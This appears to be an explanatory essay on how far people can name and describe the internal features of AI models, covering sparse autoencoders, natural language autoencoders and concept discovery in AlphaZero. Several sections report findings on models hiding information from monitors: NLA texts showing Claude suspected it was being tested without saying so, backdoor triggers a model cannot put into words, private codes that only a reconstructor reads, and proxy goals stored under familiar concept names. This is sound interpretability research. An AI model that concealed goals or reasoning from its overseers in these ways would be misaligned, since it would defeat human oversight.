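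Language models learn from text that people wrote, which could explain most of their resemblance to people. To predict what someone will write about wolves and dogs, a model has to capture how people group animals, even if other learners would group them differently. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, so human-like models may be common even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The resemblance is useful for testing while it lasts, but if it comes from human text, it may weaken as developers rely more on training that rewards results.

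Similarity between representations also doesn't determine what they are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when the person sees a dog, or a horse in poor light. Its causes alone don't determine whether it means "dog" and is sometimes activated in error, or means "dog or horse in poor light". Finding the same pattern in a second system doesn't settle this either. Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system uses the state for.

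CoinRun shows why this matters for goals. An agent that tracks the coin and one that tracks the end wall could group the training levels in exactly the same way and get a perfect similarity score. The score would fall only if the researchers thought to include levels with the coin away from the wall.

An average score can also hide a few unfamiliar features. As an invented example, suppose a model has 1,000 independent features of equal strength. A second system has 990 of them, plus ten that the first lacks. With enough inputs, their CKA would be

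990/1,000 = 0.99

Now suppose instead that the second system has exactly the same 1,000 features as the first, but half of them are three times as strong. The CKA would be

(500 × 1 + 500 × 9) / (√1,000 × √(500 × 1 + 500 × 81)) ≈ 0.78

The pair with ten unshared features gets the higher score. A low score is therefore not evidence of alien concepts, and a high score does not rule them out. If training built a goal from one of those ten features, only a method that examines features individually would be likely to find it.

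## Can people name the features of stronger models?

Some researchers examine features one at a time. With vision models, they show people what activates a feature and check what those people have understood. With language models, they usually have another model describe the feature.

### Nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some had learned from about 1 million pictures and others from 400 million. The researchers had two reasons to think that scale might help. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger model has less need to make one unit respond to several unrelated features. (A unit here is a single neuron or channel.)

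The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then guessed which of two new pictures activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to understand. When the examples were computer-generated pictures, people's scores fell as the models' accuracy rose. People did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which Olah had cited as evidence for the rising part of his curve. That rise seems to have ended early, at least for single units.

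Even the 80% figure overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new pictures were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers used less extreme pairs.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that this task is flawed because people can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, for instance, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

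They tested two of the nine models again, replacing the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In 2023, they had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and more than 26 points above it for the transformer, so the order reverses. The two baselines differ by more than the original scores did, so the 2023 results could have missed a small trend with scale in either direction.

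In their own study, Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and they did not ask people to choose between pictures. To find comparable features in each model, they used the same 559 photographs throughout and took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave them between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

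The study examined six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learn from photographs labelled by people. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on a more general task and then adapt to many uses. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone.

For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated picture and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the pointing task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The score depends on how active the feature is at that spot. Average activity scores 50 and the most active spot scores 100. Suppose the average is higher than the activity at 60% of the pixels, and the chosen spot is more active than 90% of them.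 The score is then

50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. A separate model measured how well the description fitted the parts of the photographs that activated the feature (plausibility). Another model measured how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were (agreement). The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

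| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The gaps in plausibility look small partly because the scale only runs from about 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people felt surest about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them. Someone checking a model's features for suspicious ones could therefore accept a wrong name.

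Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's performance does not predict how legible its features are. They compared the three legibility scores with performance at classifying pictures, labelling the regions of a scene, and telling which regions belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was significant, but with only six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.8 or stronger to reach significance. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification, between −0.54 and −0.77 for labelling regions, and close to zero for the third task. The results therefore give no sign that stronger models have more legible features, but they do not rule out a fairly strong tendency for stronger models to have less legible ones.

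The researchers suggest that foundation models may owe some of their success to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This would support the view that capable models use features that human concepts cannot describe. But the measurements could also mean that features spread over a whole scene are hard to point to and name, even if they track something as familiar as indoor lighting. The best predictor of legibility was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. DINOv3's training encourages concentrated features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's, even though DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models.

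Legibility was also higher in models that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement about fine similarities, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

The study tests the effects of training method better than those of model size, because five of its six models are about the same size. In the one comparison between sizes, people were better at pointing to the features of the larger model, ViT-B, than to those of ViT-S, and agreed more about what the features were. Among models of the same size, differences in training changed the pointing score by as much as 15 points.

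### Labels written by language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what activated each neuron, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. The explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method worked less well on larger models, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

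This result suggests that labelling gets harder as models grow, but it concerns neurons rather than features. Because of superposition, a neuron can mix several features, and there may be no short label for the mixture even if people have a name for each feature. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, so people may have been able to describe some of the neurons that it failed to explain.

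Researchers now apply the same idea to features from sparse autoencoders, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to several models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical current procedure, in which two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's. The model writing a description sees passages that activate the feature strongly and passages that activate it weakly. The model testing it then has to use the description to distinguish up to 50 new passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones that don't.

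In a harder version, the passages that don't activate the feature activate a similar one instead. Telling these passages apart requires distinctions closer to the fine ones that separate a proxy from the intended goal. A label that is too broad could score well when the other passages are random but badly when they activate a similar feature.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how reliable such scores are. They used two language models, with 160 million and 8 billion parameters, and four scoring methods. They varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. For one scoring method on the smaller model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation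 and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw matched the ten best in another draw about as often as chance would produce, or less.

Average scores were steadier. In tests of whether a label could be used to tell which passages activated a feature, the smaller model's average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. Given one passage that strongly activated a feature and one random passage, the test matched the label to the right passage about two times in three.

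Researchers can therefore use automatic labels to make a rough comparison of models if they use the same procedure on each. A gap between published scores for a small model and a large one could mostly reflect different procedures. The labels are even less suitable for identifying the features that people cannot describe, because a low score may come from an unlucky choice of examples.

### Neurons that different models share

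Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of model size more directly in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They gave the same inputs to separately trained models and looked for "Rosetta neurons," pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match.

Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total, roughly in proportion to the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, for example, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons:

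10^0.6 ≈ 4

Their share of all neurons would then fall to about 40% of what it was.

The Rosetta neurons also became more selective with scale. For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated a neuron most and asked whether they shared a single coherent feature. As the models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. In a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, one Rosetta neuron alone picked JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no match in other models scored 0.09.

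So larger models seem to have more neurons that people could name, but also a larger share that people could not. Dravid and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the most useful features get their own neurons and the rest stay in superposition. If so, the illegible neurons may be mixtures of features that are ordinary when separated. There is also some reason to expect the most useful features to be easier to find in larger models. But "useful" here means useful for reducing the training loss, and the features that later earn reward may be different.

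These results rely on automatic measures, not human judgement. The neuron count also does not measure features spread across many neurons, which sparse autoencoders can sometimes recover.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers can label only the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the autoencoder rebuilds, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had an FVE of at least 0.65. For the six vision models, Colin and colleagues report values from 0.71 to 0.90, so between 10% and 29% of the variation was missing. The missing part could include noise, ordinary features that the autoencoder rebuilt badly, and features that people have no name for.

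Models with a higher FVE did not tend to have more legible features. SigLIP had the highest FVE, at 0.90, but people were poor at locating its features. ViT-B had one of the lowest, at 0.72, and the best pointing score. The features an autoencoder found also depended on its random starting point. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model, about 84% of DINOv2's original features had a close match in the new set, but only about 50% of CLIP's did. Counting only the features that reappeared changed a model's pointing score by at most 3.3 points, so this instability doesn't explain the gap between supervised and foundation models.

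Even an FVE close to 1 would not guarantee that the autoencoder had found every feature that matters. As an invented example, suppose that each token activates about 100 independent features of equal strength, and that one further feature of the same strength is active on only one token in 10,000. That feature would account for about

(1/10,000)/100 = 1/1,000,000

of the variation. An autoencoder could miss it and have practically the same FVE, although a goal built on that feature could still affect what the model does in those rare cases. Methods that translate a whole activation into English do without the dictionary, but researchers still have to check what the translation omits.

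### Training a model to use named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, builds named concepts into a language model during training instead of looking for them afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made a library of over 33,000 concepts. Language models tagged millions of documents, and a clustering program grouped nearly 14 million different tags into concepts, which another language model named. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each piece of training text.

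Just before the language model produces its output, a concept module splits its activations into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part uses concepts from the library. The unnamed part has room for about 100,000 more concepts that the model learns on its own, and the residual is whatever remains. The contributions of the three parts add up to the model's score for each possible next token, so researchers can calculate exactly how much came from each part.

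The company's main measure of how far predictions depend on concepts is the share of these contributions that does not come from the residual:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The researchers trained models of different sizes with computing power spanning three orders of magnitude, and the share rose with computing power. From the smaller models, they predicted a share of 0.915 for their largest, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. A second prediction, which treated model size and training data separately, was 0.844. The actual share was 0.876. It had risen from 0.62 to 0.85 during the main stage of training, and it reached 0.893 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

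In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models also detected the named concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the unnamed ones. With more training data, the words that each named concept promotes matched its name better. A language model rated this match at 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B.

The rising share is weaker evidence that people can describe a model's concepts than it may seem, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. For illustration, suppose the contributions in a small model were 30% named, 50% unnamed and 20% residual, and those in a large one were 20%, 70% and 10%. The share would rise from 80% to 90% while the named part shrank. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes trying to identify an unnamed concept from the words that the concept most promotes. This method suggests a name,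 which still needs testing.

Removing the residual would raise the share to 1 without making any concept easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues tried this in smaller trial models but kept the residual because the models lost too much capability without it. In the finished model, however, removing it only slightly changed scores on several standard tests, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The residual may therefore matter more during training, or for abilities that those tests do not measure.

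The training also pushed the share up directly. During one stage, the researchers randomly switched off the residual 30% of the time, up from 10%, which discouraged reliance on it. The smallest models are also a poor starting point for a trend because every model used the same library, so the concept module made up about 89% of a model at the 10-million-parameter scale but only about 4% of Steerling-8B.

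A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises another worry, that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The model's design largely addresses this because each concept contributes directly to the output. When researchers strengthened a concept inside an early version, a language model's rating of how strongly the concept appeared in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2. Further training raised the score to 1.25.

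But a concept can affect the output without meaning quite what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model learning to predict text can store extra information under a named concept. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, but they phased out these replacements before training ended. A proxy goal could therefore depend on information stored under a familiar name, where a tester would be less likely to look for it.

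Human checks of the library gave mixed results. Nine people looked at lists of words associated with 100 of its concepts. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For a smaller set of concepts, people rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. These checks did not cover how the trained model uses the library's concepts.

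The study shows that developers can make larger models more legible by some measures if they train for it. It does not show that ordinary models become more legible as they grow, since developers do not usually train them to use a fixed list of concepts. Guide Labs has a stake in the result, because it offers Steerling-8B through its product Clarity and presents its method as a way to build more capable interpretable models. But the company has released the model's weights, so outside researchers could calculate how much of each prediction comes from named concepts.

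## How much of a model's internal state can be put into English?

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation as a mixture of features from its dictionary, and somebody still has to name those features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text, then reconstructs the activation from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the text must have carried. This reconstruction score can be either lower or higher than the share of a model's internal state that people can describe.

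### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both copies of the language model whose activations researchers want to read (the target model). One, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a single word would normally go, and writes a few short snippets of text. The other, the reconstructor, takes the snippets and outputs an estimate of the original activation. An NLA normally reads just one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the target model.

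An ordinary language model isn't trained to take an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when given one. So researchers give the verbalizer and the reconstructor some initial training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes each one, guessing what a model would be representing internally as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target model's activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

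The main training needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes texts about each activation, and reinforcement learning strengthens those that bring the reconstructor closest to the original. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from its errors on the same texts. Both parts are reducing the same loss:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and |h − ĥ|² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Apart from the warm start and this penalty, nothing in the training favours text that is readable or true.

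### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the result as a fraction of variance explained (FVE), as they do for sparse autoencoders. With h̄ as the mean activation, the formula is:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

As an invented example, suppose there are only two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (3, 1) and (0, 2), its squared errors are 2 and 4, which average 3. Then

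FVE = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and researchers first scale them all to the same length.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the main training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors.

Humans may still be able to describe the remaining 20% to 40% of a model's state. One reason is that the FVE was still rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the final figure depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

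The texts are also short. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them under 500 tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers they released for open models write 130 tokens on average and 150 at most. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits, so 150 tokens can carry at most about 2,600 bits, even if the text doesn't have to make sense. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, that is about 0.6 bits per number, less than the one bit needed to record whether each number is above or below its average. NLAs do better than this suggests because the numbers vary together. Still, much of what they miss could be fine detail about ordinary features, such as exactly how strong each one is.

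A text can also contain true information that does not raise its score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, which can be pictured as pointing north, south, east and west. A text that places the activation on the east–west line rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of east and west is the centre, which is also the average of all four directions. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, and its best guess is the centre with or without the text, so the text does not raise the score.

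### Reading the model or copying the input

The recovered share can overstate how much of the model's internal state an NLA has put into words. An activation depends heavily on the words the model has just read, so an NLA can score well by repeating them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on the open model Qwen3-8B. Standard NLAs quote less, with texts that shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the input. But a good part of what they recover is probably still information about the latest words, which anyone could get by reading the input.

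NLAs do find some information that isn't in the input. Torrielli and colleagues used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They gave models with different secrets the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. Where the input was identical, the NLA's text named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. An NLA that only rewrote the input would have produced the same text for every model. The NLAs had not been trained on the fine-tuned models.

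Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from NLA texts about its own activations than from the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, guessed much better than Qwen from the documents, so they did contain the relevant clues. Qwen had apparently encoded more about the authors than it could report when asked.

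In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verbalizer responds systematically to combinations of activations. They took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", added the activations for "king" and "woman", and subtracted the one for "man". The verbalizer's text for the result contained the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the verbalizer never mentioned the fourth word when given the third word's activation alone, it still mentioned it 77% to 82% of the time when given the combination.

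### Invented details

NLA texts contain many false statements about the input. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the text about a rhyming couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes are right more often than claims about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for neighbouring tokens. They therefore read NLA texts for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods.

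Lek and colleagues split the texts into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the input. For all four open models with released NLAs, the input contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased with FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models.

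False claims can remain in the text because they help with reconstruction. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the input gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the text has "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong surnames share letters with the right one, which may be enough to make the reconstruction more accurate.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a reader can learn from such texts. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true description and several false ones that differed from it in only one or two claims. Another model tried to pick the true description. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, it scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. When it read the NLA text instead,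 it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Readers of Qwen's NLA texts scored 58% to 74% when they only had to tell which conversation a description belonged to. The texts are therefore weakest at conveying the kind of fine distinction that separates a proxy from the intended goal.

Changing the training can reduce the number of false claims. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trained it to remove the noise. Text that rules out some possibilities then helps the reconstructor even if it leaves their average unchanged, as in the compass example. Compared with their standard NLAs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B and from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the texts remained about as useful for answering questions. Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true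 claims directly. This worked when they did it briefly at the end of training, but when they did it throughout, the verbalizer avoided errors by writing vaguer text.

### Text that only the reconstructor understands

A copy of the target model reads the text and determines the score, and it can learn to use text that people can't understand. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. They think enough further training could eventually garble a normal NLA's text too.

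They looked for hidden codes in their finished NLAs by rewording the texts, shuffling the snippets and translating them into French. These changes should have broken any code that depended on particular words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "doctor" for "lawyer" and "lawyer" for "doctor", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but people would misread every text about either profession. To test for such private conventions, Denamganaï gave the texts to a reconstructor from a different NLA. It did as well as the original reconstructor on texts from Qwen's NLA but not always on texts from Gemma's,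 so Gemma's NLA probably has some private conventions. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers began training an NLA on deliberately implausible summaries. That NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

If a model had features with no English equivalent, an invented code would be a natural way for an NLA to convey them. The warm start and the style penalty both discourage such codes, so keeping the text readable could mean losing exactly those features. The garbled text in some runs may be such a code, but it might equally be a compact shorthand for ordinary content.

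### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a true and readable text may not explain what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with an imagined NLA text about a state that becomes active on apologetic words such as "unfortunately". The text lists those words and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new wording made the reconstruction less accurate.

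Šekrst and Geld contrast this with tests that change a model's internal state to see how its output changes. When earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

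Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests with NLAs. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as predicted, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made the model give odd numbers more often.

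Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect behaviour. They reply that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score, and still doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or something else. They raise the same doubt about a finding from Anthropic. In 16% of cases in one coding evaluation, NLA texts showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The difference is real, but a state that represents only that a prompt looks artificial could also produce it.

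They are right about the score, and their proposed remedy is practical. Researchers would report what identifies a state separately from any claims about its role, and treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read a model's goals directly from the text than for describability, because whether a feature is part of a goal depends on what the model does with it. A tester who knows when a feature is active can still build a test around it without knowing its role.

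### Comparisons between models of different sizes

FVE might fall as models grow if larger models have more content that English cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a lower FVE for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the less capable Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. But the Opus NLA's texts did best on four of five tests of whether the texts contained known information. The researchers also chose each training budget to suit the model, and they warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison across scale.

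Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the four released NLAs in the same way and found that FVE rose with model size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B's FVE on prompts about secret words fell by an average of 0.31 but was still comparable to that of the original Qwen2.5-7B, so the gap between the two original models must have been large. However, the study used only about 20 prompts per model, and the FVE figures reported when the NLAs were released differed much less, ranging from 0.75 to 0.80.

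Lek and colleagues' results for the same four NLAs also favour the larger models to some extent:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct answers about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The four models have different architectures, and only the two Gemma models belong to the same family, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size.

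*SAEVerbalizer* compares three sizes of Gemma-3, using language models trained to describe sparse autoencoder features. At similar depths and with the same number of training examples, accuracy on one measure was 8.9% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 21.9% for the one with 4 billion and 40.3% for the one with 27 billion. But each size had its own sparse autoencoder, so some of the rise may come from differences in the features.

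None of these comparisons shows that internal states become harder to put into words as models get larger. But in all of them, the model that writes the descriptions grows along with the model it describes. A larger model could have stranger internal states and still get better scores because its copy writes better descriptions. All of the open models are also far weaker than today's leading systems, so the comparisons provide little evidence about what happens above human level.

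### Information that does not reach the text

Denamganaï found a clear case of information that was in the activations but largely missing from the text. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the first answer. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the activations, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about whether it had affected the answer. This fact is easy to put into words, so an omission alone is not a sign of an alien concept.

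Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information might not appear in the verbalizer's text. First, the activation may not contain it, which is how they are inclined to explain poor results on a similar hint task with a different model. Second, the information may be there but add little to reconstruction. In their experiments, reconstruction improved later in training even as the texts became less informative about a book's historical period and the mathematical techniques the model might have used. Third, the verbalizer may not have learned to report the information yet. This seemed to be true of secret words, which it named more and more often for most of the training.

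How much an NLA can put into English also depends on which layer it reads. For six of the models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA found the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. An NLA that read 28 layers at once recovered these words better, so some information that looks inexpressible from a single layer is recorded in other layers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning a model cannot put it into words. In their example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They say this has not seemed to be a barrier in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor who relies on NLA texts may never find out what the texts omit.

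People can sometimes describe what a model cannot verbalize. For example, a backdoor's trigger could be an ordinary phrase that people would understand immediately if another tool found it. A feature with no English name might still be conveyed by a paraphrase or a list of examples. But if the feature is rarely active, omitting it barely lowers an NLA's FVE, and the same is true for a sparse autoencoder.

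The successes so far don't show which of these would happen, because they all involve things that people can already name, such as a secret word, a writer's native language or a suspicion of being tested. A more direct experiment would be to train a model to use a cue that people can detect only with instruments, and then see whether people could recognize the cue from the NLA's text.

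## Can people learn concepts that machines found first?

People might be able to learn, from examples, some of the features that a model's English descriptions miss. Testers could then use those concepts to describe proxies that they could not describe before. Board games are the clearest test, because programs have long played them better than any human. If the programs' play depends on concepts that people lack, researchers can look for those concepts, teach them to expert players, and see whether the experts choose better moves.

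### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for familiar chess concepts in its network and checked when each appeared in training and in which layers. According to the published version, they could calculate many human concepts accurately from the trained network's activations, although the network had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts appeared around when the program's opening play was developing fastest.

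McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate. This supports the view that capable learners settle on shared concepts. But they mostly looked for concepts that people already had, so they could easily have missed others.

### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for concepts that people might lack. They treated a concept as a direction among the activations of one layer. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so in each position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that a concept explained the preference, and looked for a direction v that satisfied this condition at every step:

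v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the pattern of activations in the chosen line, z⁻ is the pattern at the same step in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the chosen line gives (5, 2) and the rejected line gives (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the inequality because 5 is more than 3, but (0, 1) fails because 2 is less than 4. Comparisons with more rejected lines rule out more directions, and the method favours a remaining direction that uses few activations. For concepts that a plan is meant to avoid, the researchers reversed the inequality.

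The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A concept that settles such a disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero learned late in training.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports a test on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the directions satisfied the condition on about 92% of new examples. Strengthening a theme's direction in the network could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the program was using at least some of these directions to choose moves.

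### What the filters removed

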